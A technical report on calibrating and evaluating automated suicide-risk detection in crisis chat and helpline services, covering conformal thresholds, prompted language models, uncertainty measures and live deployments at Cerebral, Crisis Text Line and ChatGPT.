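### Averages, groups and individuals

A class-specific guarantee is still an average over everyone in the class, so, like the shared threshold for news articles in African languages, it can meet its target overall while missing it for one group. As Angelopoulos and Bates note, no method can guarantee the same set coverage for every individual without further assumptions about the data.

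Zhou and Wang's tests on AI-generated images used a single threshold meant to keep fakes to 20% of the images the system accepted. The actual share was at most 2% for fakes from two of the generators and 23% to 30% for fakes from two others.

If a service knows each person's group, it can calibrate each group separately, but guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% then requires at least 9 high-risk calibration cases per group, and 1% requires at least 99. Some methods adapt to individual cases instead. *Conformal Depression Prediction* (Li and Zhou, 2024) estimates depression severity from people's faces and uses similar cases to adjust the width of each prediction interval, which gives an approximate guarantee for each kind of input.

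### When new cases come from a different source

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability. The calibration cases and the new case must come from the same source, so that every order of arrival is equally likely. Several conversations from one person can violate this, because they resemble each other more than they resemble other people's. For the same reason, *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* calibrates on people instead of single coughs.

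A change in language can break the guarantee without any visible sign, because the threshold stays the same and the system keeps clearing people as before. Suppose 10% of high-risk messages score below the threshold, and new slang then lowers the scores of high-risk messages by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the miss rate rises to 22%. A drop of one standard deviation raises it to 39%.

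A change in prevalence invalidates only some of the guarantees. Suppose that 5% of people are high-risk, and that the prediction sets omit the correct label for 48% of them and for 8% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 10%. If the high-risk share rises to 15%, the overall rate becomes 14%, even though the error rate within each group is unchanged. A class-specific guarantee still holds, because each threshold depends on only one class. But with a miss rate of 10%, the number of high-risk people missed would rise from 5 to 15 in every 1,000 people, and high-risk people would make up a larger share of those cleared.

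In practice, the people often change along with the prevalence. In *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design*, error rates matched their targets in the internal validation group but not for patients from elsewhere. Zhou and Wang calibrated their image detector on four generators and tested it on three others. With a limit of 20%, the certified threshold never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three.

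### Reweighting and continuous adjustment

If the mix of people changes, the developer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose teenagers wrote 20 of the 100 high-risk calibration messages but now write 60% of such messages. The developer then gives each teenager's message a weight of 3 and each adult's a weight of 0.5, and sets the threshold from the weighted scores. The weighted sample is only as informative as 50 equally weighted cases, so the true miss rate can be further from its target.

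Reweighting requires the developer to know or estimate how the mix of messages has changed. The same wording must also still imply the same risk. The calibration set must contain messages similar to the new ones, because reweighting can't account for slang that nobody used when the service collected its data.

If the data change gradually, the service can keep recalibrating on a moving window of its most recent labelled cases. Angelopoulos and Bates tested this on temperature forecasts with an abrupt change in the data, and the method recovered quickly. The guarantee weakens as the difference between the old and new data grows. If the probability of any event differs by up to 5 percentage points between them, a 90% guarantee can fall to 80%. In practice, nobody knows how large the difference is, so the service has to use judgement to choose the window's length.

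The window also needs a steady supply of labelled high-risk cases. If 5% of conversations are high-risk and a service labels 100 random conversations a week, it takes about 20 weeks to collect 99 high-risk cases. By then the oldest cases may no longer be representative. Responders' own assessments of the people they talk to can supply labels much faster.

Adaptive methods adjust the threshold after every labelled case. To aim for a 10% miss rate, the system lowers the clearing threshold by nine small steps after each miss and raises it by one step after each high-risk case it catches. These steps balance only when one high-risk case in ten is missed, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the messages change. But this works only if the service finds out about its misses. If most of them go unnoticed, the threshold keeps rising and the system clears more and more people who are in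 danger.

### The gap in research on suicide risk

No published study appears to have tested conformal prediction on crisis messages or other text labelled for suicide risk, but the method suits text. The 2024 survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* reports good results for the class-specific version on unbalanced tasks such as sentiment analysis.

The closest work on self-harm offers a different kind of guarantee. In *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Karnam and Joshi (2026) repeatedly asked a language model whether a text was safe, unsafe or in need of escalation, stopping when one answer was clearly the most common. If none emerged within a set number of attempts, the text passed to the next of three reviewing roles, all played by language models, and finally to a person. With high probability, each role either gives the answer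 that the model would give most often or escalates. That answer can still be wrong, and the guarantee holds even if the model labels a cry for help as safe every time.

Every version that gave any answers missed the same five of the 50 posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people. Karnam and Joshi blame this partly on the labels, which came from the forum's name. Two of the five writers denied any suicidal intent, and one was asking how to help someone else. The other two expressed their distress indirectly. In the researchers' main version, which allowed up to 100 attempts per role, only 2 of the 250 Reddit posts in the test reached a person.

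## Language models as risk assessors: an experiment with five sensitivity settings

Setting a conformal threshold requires labelled cases, and training a classifier requires many more. A service can skip the training by using a general-purpose language model with written instructions (a prompt) to judge whether a message suggests a risk of suicide. The prompt's wording then largely determines how readily the model flags a case. In an experiment on conversations from a working mental health chatbot, researchers gave one model five prompts of increasing sensitivity. The model missed 87% of the at-risk cases with the least sensitive prompt and none with the most sensitive, but false alarms rose as misses fell.

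### Measuring a prompted model's uncertainty

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt asks for "yes" or "no", a developer can turn the probabilities of those two tokens into a score:

p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

With 0.12 for "yes" and 0.48 for "no", the score is 0.2. It measures how strongly the model favours one answer under this prompt, and without calibration it is not a probability of risk. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the score may be close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning already points to one answer. For longer answers, developers can average the log probabilities of the tokens, but a low average may only mean that there are many ways to word the same answer.

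A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. The model generates that figure as text, like the rest of its output, and Hu's models were overconfident, so a service has to check such figures against outcomes. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) separates confidence in a particular answer from confidence that the question can be answered. A model might report 90% confidence that "ok thanks" is harmless, even though two words contain almost no evidence about risk.

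Repeated sampling runs the same prompt several times with some randomness and counts the answers as votes. The result depends heavily on the rule for combining them. If a model has a 30% chance of flagging a message on each run, four independent runs will produce at least one flag 76% of the time, but three or more flags only 8% of the time.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used both rules to audit Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs most of them. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read the flagged conversations that Ash's safety classifier had missed.

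| Votes needed for a flag | Flagged, per 10,000 conversations | Sent to clinicians | Confirmed by clinicians | Review efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 (September 2025) | 576 | 276 | 45 | 16% |
| 3 of 4 (December 2025) | 224 | 68 | 35 | 51% |

Under the stricter rule, clinicians had three quarters less to read, but they also confirmed ten fewer cases. The two samples come from different months, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference. Nobody read the conversations that received no votes, so any cases missed unanimously would not have been found.

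Semantic entropy extends voting to free-text answers. Software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Suppose ten assessments of a message all use different words, but six describe a wish to die and four describe exhaustion from work. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 3.3 bits, while grouping them by meaning gives 0.97 bits. If the model can answer only yes or no, the groups are the same as the votes, so semantic entropy adds nothing to voting.

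### When all the measures are wrong together

None of these measures helps if the model misreads a message the same way every time. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* makes this point about widely memorized misconceptions, which a model can repeat consistently and with high stated confidence. In crisis messages, coded language could have the same effect. Some people call their self-harm scars "relief lines". A model that always takes the phrase literally will give "no" a high probability and report high confidence. Its votes will be unanimous, and the entropy will be zero.

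One Ash user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed it. The chatbot recognized the code and offered crisis resources, presumably because it could use the earlier explanation. Extra context solved a problem that running the classifier again would not have solved.

Agreement between runs can also be much higher than agreement with experts. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (2025) measured both on a nursing scale for suicide risk, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the high-risk category, alpha was at least 0.89 among the model's own ratings but at most 0.60 between the model's ratings and the human ones. A service that treated unanimous votes as a sign of accuracy would have trusted these ratings too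 much.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on short factual and medical questions. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right. The table shows how well each method separated wrong from right answers on general-knowledge questions.

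| Model | AUC, semantic entropy | AUC, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Many of Qwen's answers had an entropy of zero, and some of these were wrong. An AUC of 0.844 does not show how much these errors matter for deferral. If half of a model's answers have zero entropy and 10% of those are wrong, no entropy threshold can bring selective risk below 10%, because the zero-entropy answers are tied and the service must accept all of them or none.

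On biomedical questions, entropy thresholds could not bring Ministral's error rate down to 15% unless it answered hardly any questions. When Phillips and colleagues tuned a threshold to meet a strict error limit, the error rate on new questions was well above that limit. Adding the correctness probe usually helped, though not reliably for semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions.

These were small models answering questions with known answers, so the size of the effect on crisis messages is unknown. A probe also requires labelled messages and access to the model's internals, and companies that sell models through an API usually don't provide that access.

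### Five prompts and 200 conversation segments

The experiment with five prompts used 200 segments of real chatbot conversations. Five clinical experts labelled each segment independently, and the researchers compared the model's answers with the experts' consensus. The researchers varied only the prompt and did not train the model. The model answered in under a second on average, fast enough to check every turn of a conversation.

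The model found 98.9% of the at-risk segments with the second most sensitive prompt and all of them with the most sensitive. A sensitivity of 98.9% is consistent with one miss among about 90 at-risk segments, so nearly half of the sample was probably at risk. On that estimate, the model found only about 12 of the 90 with the least sensitive prompt. Even with the most sensitive prompt, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, by the same calculation as for audits.

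A program that flags everything also has a sensitivity of 100%, so the value of the most sensitive prompt depends on how many false alarms it produces. Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) tested a similar set of prompts in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*. They gave two models a balanced prompt, a conservative one and an ultra-sensitive one that told the model to choose "suicide" when in doubt. Half of the Reddit posts in their test were suicidal, so the false alarm rates can be calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

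| Model and prompt | Sensitivity | False alarms among non-suicidal posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced | 84.8% | 14% |
| GPT-5, conservative | 89.9% | 15% |
| GPT-5, ultra-sensitive | 99.98% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, balanced | 90.5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, conservative | 93.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ultra-sensitive | 99.7% | 54% |

Both models detected more suicidal posts with the conservative prompt than with the balanced one. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt described as cautious or sensitive will work as described, and has to measure its effect on labelled cases.

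The ultra-sensitive prompt would be a poor choice for most services. At the rates in the table, GPT-5 would catch all 20 high-risk messages among 1,000 but raise about 800 false alarms. Even if a miss counts as much as 50 false alarms, as in the earlier example, the conservative prompt's errors are equivalent to only about 250 false alarms, so the last few percentage points of sensitivity are not worth the additional false alarms.

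Language models can do much better on clear messages. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompted model from the health technology company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages. Its sensitivity was 0.990 and its specificity 0.992. If 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of its flags would be correct. But 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly, and the two clinicians who labelled the set agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). On 794 messages from another dataset, specificity fell to 0.859. At the same 2% prevalence, only about one flag in eight would be correct.

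A service could also combine several prompts into a deferral rule. It would flag the segments that the model flags with the least sensitive prompt, clear those it clears with the most sensitive one, and send the rest to a person. With the five prompts in the experiment, reviewers would receive about 87% of the at-risk segments, provided that each prompt also catches everything the less sensitive ones catch. The number of harmless segments they receive would depend on the false alarms from the most sensitive prompt.

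The researchers propose an "emergency mode" for chatbots instead. A cautious detector would run separately from the model that talks to the user. If the detector flagged a possible crisis, the chatbot would continue to offer support under stricter safety rules. A false alarm does less harm in this design than in a crisis queue, because it changes how the chatbot behaves without necessarily using a counsellor's time.

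### Are the remaining errors unavoidable?

The cases the model got wrong closely matched those on which the clinicians disagreed. The researchers conclude that these errors mostly reflect irreducible (data) uncertainty rather than a failure of the model. If they are right, a better model would prevent few of these errors, and a service should concentrate on what happens after a case is flagged.

This can't be true of the misses at the lowest setting. With a different prompt, the same model flagged all of those segments, so the text must have contained enough information to identify them. Only the trade-off could be irreducible, meaning that no model could avoid those misses without raising as many false alarms.

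Clinicians' disagreement is good evidence that a text is ambiguous, but it doesn't prove that the model's error was unavoidable. Indirect wording can both divide clinicians and expose a weakness in the model. If three clinicians recognize a veiled reference to suicide and two don't, the model may have missed it for the same reason the two did, and a better model might catch it. Running five prompts on one model doesn't rule this out, because the model's training is the same for all five.

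The consensus label is unreliable in close cases. If 60% of all clinicians would consider a segment at risk, a majority of five randomly chosen clinicians would still label it "not at risk" about one time in three. Some of the model's apparent errors on disputed segments may therefore come from which clinicians were chosen.

Other studies suggest that both explanations are partly right. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* looked at patients' written reasons for seeking online mental health care. For 42 patients who had suicidal thoughts with a plan, GPT-4 had found no explicit sign of risk in the text. It predicted the plan for 2 of them, while individual clinicians predicted it for between 2 and 15. The clinician who identified 15 (36%) also raised false alarms for 18 of 109 other patients (17%). The difference between these rates shows that the texts contained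 some information GPT-4 hadn't used. Still, even this clinician missed 27 of the 42, probably because many of the texts gave no hint. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, since its failure to find warning signs determined which texts were included.

In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence of avoidable errors. They inserted 400 statements, with or without suicidal thoughts, at different depths in eight transcripts and asked 49 models and eight clinicians to classify them. The models' F1 scores fell when more conversation came before the statement, while the clinicians' average stayed at 0.86 after 200 turns. Repeating the instructions recovered most of the loss in therapy transcripts for the top models, so ambiguity in the statements can't have caused the loss. Eight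 of the nine proprietary models nevertheless scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns, which shows that a model can be better than clinicians overall and still make errors that a simple change would prevent.

A direct test would compare each clinician with the consensus of the other four, then compare the model with the same four at the same false alarm rate. If the model missed more cases than the clinicians did, it would be missing something that people can find in the text. Even a few errors on segments where all five clinicians agreed would be another warning sign.

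### A small classifier in front of a panel

Large models cost more to run than small ones, so a service may want to use them only for difficult messages. Song and colleagues' system first scores each post with a BERT model trained on Reddit posts. If the post is short and BERT's confidence is high, the system accepts BERT's answer. It passes all other posts to a second stage, which has two versions. In one, a language model votes three times, once with each of the three prompts described above, and BERT breaks ties. In the other, a language model extracts six features, such as a plan or a farewell, and a set of simpler classifiers combines them with BERT's score.

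The Reddit posts came from a forum for suicidal people and a forum for teenagers, and the forum determined each post's label. Song and colleagues treat the suicidal posts as mostly explicit. For implicit statements, they used 1,605 posts that a language model had written to express suicidal thoughts indirectly.

| System | Sensitivity, explicit | F1 score, explicit | Sensitivity, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
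| BERT alone | 96.7% | 97.4% | 88.5% |
| Two stages, panel of votes | 98.7% | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Two stages, extracted features | 98.1% | 98.0% | 99.4% |

All the implicit posts were suicidal, so that test can't reveal any false alarms.

On the explicit posts, BERT settled 68% of cases in the first stage. Alone, it would have missed about 380 of the 11,603 suicidal posts in the test, and the panel reduced the misses to about 150. BERT had cleared roughly 80 of those 150 with high confidence, so they never reached the panel. Improving the panel could remove only about half of the remaining misses.

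The risk of confident misses is greater with implicit statements, because they may contain nothing that resembles the suicidal posts BERT was trained on. Song and colleagues didn't test this. They sent all 1,605 implicit posts directly to the second stage, but a live service wouldn't know which messages were implicit.

BERT alone missed 185 of these posts. If the first stage had confidently cleared half of them, the whole system's sensitivity would have been about 94% instead of 99.9%. The length rule might have caught many of them, since the implicit posts averaged 420 tokens, compared with 168 for the Reddit posts. The rule would do little for a text line, where an implicit message might be as short as "I've found someone to take the dog."

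The panel could take over much of the random auditing of cleared messages, since a language model can read far more of them than people can. However, it may miss some of the same risks as the first stage, so people still need to check part of the sample. Asking the person directly can also fail to reveal risk. Song and colleagues cite a study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last conversations.

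### Detecting risk turn by turn

A service also needs to know when risk first becomes visible during a conversation. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for this called CRADLE-Dialogue. It contains 600 dialogues, with 4,527 user messages, that GPT-5 generated from real Reddit posts. Four mental health professionals marked "alert" turns, where the first ambiguous sign of a possible crisis appears, and "confirm" turns, where the type of crisis becomes explicit. The types include suicidal thoughts, self-harm and domestic violence, and each label also indicates whether the crisis is ongoing or past.

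An alert would be a natural point for a service to defer the conversation to a human reviewer or ask a direct question. But only 203 of the 417 dialogues with a confirm also had an alert, so even a perfect system would have had no early warning in the other 214.

The table shows F1 scores for three ways of counting a correct answer.

| Model | Right label at the exact turn | Right label anywhere in the dialogue | Anywhere, confirms only |
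|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on similar dialogues | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The models had the most trouble with early warnings. Of the 237 alerts, the open model gpt-oss-120b labelled 127 as no crisis, and Gemini did so for 99. Gemini also skipped the ambiguous stage 58 times by naming a specific crisis too soon. In one published example, a user announced being 100 days "clean", and all the models shown missed this sign of past self-harm.

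The exact-turn score does not distinguish a short delay from a complete failure. A model that recognizes a crisis one turn late gets one miss and one false alarm, though a counsellor might hardly notice the delay. The human labels are also uncertain. Before the experts resolved their disagreements, kappas on turns involving a crisis were between 0.51 and 0.75.

The models in the table date from 2025, and a newer one did far better on an easier version of the task. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 whole dialogues from the benchmark. The model flagged all 58 with ongoing active suicidal thoughts and cleared 307 of 309 with no sign of a current crisis. This comparison left out the other 233 dialogues, including those with only an alert. It also can't show whether the model would have recognized the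 danger during the conversation.

Checking every turn gives a model more chances to raise a false alarm. One open model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrongly flagged 24.5% of the turns without a crisis label. Users wrote about 7.5 messages per dialogue, so if the errors were independent, the model would flag 88% of harmless dialogues at least once. Even a false alarm rate of 1% per turn would affect about 7% of them. Errors tend to cluster within conversations, which lowers these figures. A service should still set its threshold using whole conversations, because a single flag brings in a reviewer.

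## A system in use: crisis messages flagged for human review in a chat service

Most of the experiments described so far ran on stored data, but the telehealth system from the first section went into live use. For a month, Swaminathan and colleagues recorded what happened to the messages it flagged. The system sent a message to a crisis specialist when the message's risk score passed a low threshold, and it did not measure the model's uncertainty. Specialists saw most flagged messages within about ten minutes, but it is somewhat unclear from the study how many crises the system missed and which threshold it actually used.

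### Training on 1,202 messages

The messages came from Cerebral, a US online mental health company. Its patients write to their care teams about appointments and prescriptions, and some use the same chat when they are in crisis. Fewer than one message in 100 is a crisis message, so the researchers first kept only messages that contained at least one of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". Of 596 messages chosen at random from these, only 17 were crisis messages. To find more, the researchers used the company's log of known crises and labelled 606 messages that the patients in it had sent in the seven days before the crisis, of which 365 were crisis messages.

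A crisis could involve suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence, or self-harm without suicidal intent. Ambiguous messages also counted as crises. In Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), Swaminathan gives the example of "I need help", which could refer to an appointment or to getting out of bed. Labelling ambiguous messages this way trains the model to give them high scores, which partly serves the purpose of an uncertainty rule.

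The classifier is a logistic regression model, much simpler than the neural networks in the other cases. It gives a weight to each useful word or phrase of up to five words, adds up the weights for a message and converts the total into a probability. The researchers trained it on 721 of the labelled messages, tested it on the other 481, and retrained it on all 1,202 before launch.

### Choosing the threshold

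Six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists each estimated how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. After discussing the answers, the team settled on 20. With calibrated scores, that ratio gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 20), or 0.048. The researchers instead searched for the threshold with the lowest weighted total of missed crises and false alarms and arrived at 0.01.

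Swaminathan told Stanford HAI that the clinical teams who use a model, not its developers, should choose its cutoff. At Cerebral, clinicians helped choose the ratio, but the search turned it into a much lower cutoff.

On the 481 test messages, this threshold led to 2 misses and 284 false alarms. Counting each miss as 20 false alarms gives a total of 324. Flagging every message would have given 323, so the model was of no use at this threshold on this test set.

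The published cost formula also has a third term, marked u, which the paper doesn't explain. It may have stood for uncertain messages, but the results contain no such category.

### From the chat to a crisis specialist

Every ten minutes, a program collected the new messages and discarded those without any of the listed terms. It scored the rest and posted those above the threshold to a Slack channel, a shared workspace for the crisis team. Each post showed the message, the time and a link to the patient's record. A specialist read it, decided what to do, and clicked "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged". The program saved these answers for evaluating and retraining the model.

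Other staff read the messages that the system didn't flag, and company policy required them to pass any crisis to the specialists. If the system missed a crisis message, it therefore waited longer, but a person still read it.

### Results of the live test

The live test ran from 1 to 31 October 2022 and covered 102,471 messages from 32,803 patients. The table compares the model's results on the earlier test set with those on the live messages that passed the filter.

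| | Earlier test set | Live test, after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 481 | 9,795 |
| Share that were crises | 33% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.35 | 0.66 |

In the live test, these rates correspond to about 515 correct flags and 270 false alarms, or roughly 25 flags a day. Daily sensitivity ranged from 0.89 to 1.00, and daily positive predictive value (also called precision) ranged from 0.48 to 0.85. With about 17 crises a day, missing two is enough to lower sensitivity to 0.89.

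Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the better live results mainly to easier messages. Many of the non-crisis messages in the earlier set came from people who were about to have a crisis, whereas most live messages were routine. That is plausible, but their check gave a puzzling result. When they randomly removed non-crisis messages from the live data until about a third of the remaining messages were crises, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.82. Random removal shouldn't change the AUC on average, because the AUC doesn't depend on how common crises are.

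The published scores also don't fit the published threshold of 0.01. The median score for non-crisis messages in the live test was 0.019, so more than half of them scored above the threshold. That would have produced at least 4,600 false alarms instead of 270. Three quarters of these messages scored below 0.069, so a specificity of 0.97 would require a higher threshold than that. Either the summary of the scores is wrong or the live system used a different threshold, so another service shouldn't copy the 0.01 threshold.

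The number of misses is uncertain too. The researchers reviewed 17 misses, including 4 that the filter had removed because they used unlisted phrases such as "tired of being alive". However, another table in the paper lists 28 crises among the messages the filter removed. If that count is right, the whole system found about 92% of crises, not the reported 98%.

Both counts include only misses that somebody noticed, because the researchers assumed that an unflagged message was harmless unless a specialist recorded it as a crisis. If one in 1,000 unflagged messages had been an unrecorded crisis, there would have been about 100 more misses, and sensitivity would have been close to 80%. The researchers could have checked their assumption by auditing a random sample of about 3,000 unflagged messages.

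### Response times before and after

Before the launch, responses to chat messages took more than nine hours on average. During the live test, the daily median time from a patient sending a flagged message to a specialist triaging it ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. Specialists usually responded within a minute of the Slack post. Almost all the rest of the delay came before the post, partly because the program ran only every ten minutes. Running it every minute would save about four and a half minutes on average.

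The comparison exaggerates the improvement if a few very long waits raised the earlier average. If nine messages get an answer in 10 minutes and the tenth waits 90 hours, the average is more than nine hours, but the median is still 10 minutes. The earlier figure also appears to cover chat messages in general, while the later one covers only flagged messages and so leaves out patients whose crises the model missed.

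The study had no control group, so changes in staffing or in the patients may have contributed. The measured time also ended when a specialist clicked a button, which may have been before anyone contacted the patient. The study is good evidence that specialists can see flagged messages within minutes, but it can't show how much sooner patients received help, or whether fewer of them were hospitalized or attempted suicide.

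### Staffing and alarm fatigue

The number of specialists a service needs depends mainly on its false alarms, because crises are rare. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages a month, 0.5% of them crises, and screens them all with a classifier that has 98% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The classifier would find 490 of the 500 crises, miss 10 and raise 2,985 false alarms. Cerebral had about a tenth as many false alarms because its filter brought specificity over all messages to about 99.7%. The table shows how specificity affects the workload if each review takes three minutes.

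| Specificity over all messages | False alarms | Total reviews | Share that are crises | Hours of review a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2,985 | 3,475 | 14% | 174 |
| 99% | 995 | 1,485 | 33% | 74 |
| 99.7% | 299 | 789 | 62% | 39 |

Even 174 hours is little more than one full-time job. But a service that promises a review within minutes needs someone on duty at all hours, which takes at least four full-time people.

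Monthly totals also don't show evening peaks. If one reviewer is on duty and flags arrive at four times the average rate, a classifier with 97% specificity produces nearly 19 flags an hour, and the reviewer can handle 20. A standard queueing model, with random arrivals and variable review times averaging three minutes, gives an average wait of about 43 minutes if the peak lasts long enough. At 99.7% specificity, the average wait is less than one minute. False alarms can therefore delay help for people the classifier has correctly flagged.

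They can also lead to alarm fatigue, which Sawhney and colleagues raised as a risk for the Reddit classifier. Reviewers who recognize 99% of the 490 flagged crises miss about 5, but if their attention slips and they recognize only 90%, they miss 49, nearly five times as many as the classifier misses. Lowering the threshold can therefore cause reviewers to miss more additional crises through fatigue than the classifier newly flags.

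The Cerebral study couldn't have detected this. When a specialist clicked "inappropriately flagged", the message counted as a false alarm, and the researchers didn't review false alarms. A crisis that a tired specialist dismissed would have lowered the model's positive predictive value without being counted as a miss. A service can check for this by having a second specialist review some dismissed messages without seeing the first decision.

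### Forecasting the number of reviews

Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, recommend that before using a model, a helpline should test it on consecutive calls as they arrive and tell staff how many extra reviews to expect each week.

The study's own data show why a selected sample isn't enough. The transcripts came from Lebanon's national suicide prevention line, but only from calls lasting five to ten minutes, and fewer than 40% of those had the information needed for the study. The high-risk test set had 60 calls, of which 18 (30%) were high-risk. The best model, which worked on English translations, found 16 of the 18 and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42.

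Suppose a helpline receives 500 calls a week and 10% are high-risk. At the rates in the test, the model would flag about 44 high-risk calls and 64 others, for a total of about 108 reviews a week. But the test was so small that the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 93%. That uncertainty alone means the total could range from about 75 to 170, and staff should be told the range as well as the estimate.

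Cerebral's model raised far fewer false alarms in use than its test results suggested. On the earlier test set, it wrongly flagged 88% of non-crisis messages. At that rate, the live messages that passed the filter would have produced more than 8,000 false alarms in October, about 30 times the actual number. The team would have needed to test the model on consecutive messages to get a realistic estimate.

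### What an uncertainty rule could add

There is a good case for the simpler rule. It needs only one model and one score, and it follows directly from weighing a miss against a false alarm. A specialist who reviews a real crisis also starts to help the patient, so the review is useful even when the model was right. In the comment moderation benchmark, by contrast, a review was useful only if it corrected an error, and severity and uncertainty each did better under different conditions.

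With a threshold of 0.01, specialists already see every message with a mid-range score, so adding a rule that flags scores near 0.5 would change almost nothing. An added rule could help only with messages that score very low because the model doesn't recognize their language.

In logistic regression, words and phrases without a weight add nothing to the total, so any message made up entirely of them gets the same default score, whatever it means. The service could measure what share of each message's words appeared in the training data and send the messages with the lowest shares to a person. This rule would also have to cover messages that the filter removes, since the model never scores them. It might have caught "tired of being alive", but it would probably miss a crisis described entirely in familiar, harmless-looking words.

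The test found no sign that the model performed worse for younger patients, who may use different slang. Among those aged 18 to 21, it missed one of about 41 crises, a sensitivity of 0.976. With so few crises, the true sensitivity could be as low as 0.87.

An added rule would also need to be precise. Sending the least familiar 1% of unflagged messages to specialists would add about 1,000 reviews a month, more than doubling their work. At Cerebral's ratio of 20 to 1, specialists would have to find at least 48 crises in those messages for the reviews to be worthwhile, but the researchers recorded only 17 misses. A rule that found 10 of the 17 would be worthwhile only if it sent at most 210 messages a month, or about seven a day. A broader rule would be easier to justify if audits found many more missed crises.

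### Current practice at Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy*, last updated in April 2026, says that automated processes may help decide the order in which people reach a volunteer, based on the urgency of their crisis. An older post, *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, says the service began in 2013 with a list of 50 words, which flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge". A model trained on past conversations reduced false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%.

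By the end of 2017, Crisis Text Line was using an ensemble of neural networks to score each texter's opening messages and move high-risk texters to the top of the queue. The service's *Detecting Crisis* reports that the ensemble identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and that the service could reach 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. The 14% of people at severe risk whom the ensemble missed would have waited in the ordinary queue. Disagreement among the networks could also be measured, but the published accounts describe only the ensemble's use for predicting risk.

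The change in the queue does not need human approval, but a volunteer then talks to the texter and can judge the risk directly. Crisis Text Line's *Code of Conduct* prohibits volunteers from using outside AI services in connection with these conversations, even to draft a reply.

### ChatGPT's trusted contact alerts

In May 2026, OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users name someone the company may alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for conversations suggesting this risk, and a small team of trained reviewers who check every case before an alert is sent. The company aims to complete each review in under an hour. The alert gives the general reason for concern but no chat details.

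Human reviewers can stop a false alert, but they can't catch a crisis that the system fails to flag. When the system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation without this notice doesn't go to human review. At Cerebral, by contrast, staff also read the unflagged messages.

Low prevalence makes human review even harder for a general chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier with 98% sensitivity and 97% specificity screened a million messages at that prevalence, it would flag 490 of the 500 messages with these signs and raise 29,985 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in 60 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, specificity would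 have to be about 99.95%. OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it doesn't give the false-positive rate.

The feature also reaches only people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't mention it to a new user during registration and that the feature didn't work in voice mode. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers.

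None of the three organizations publishes an uncertainty threshold, and only the Cerebral study gives a threshold for the risk score.

| Service | What a flag does | Does a person check first? | Published risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral, 2022 | Shows the message to crisis specialists | Yes, before anyone contacts the patient | 0.01, though the published scores don't fit it |
| Crisis Text Line | Moves the texter up the queue | No, but a volunteer then talks to them | None |
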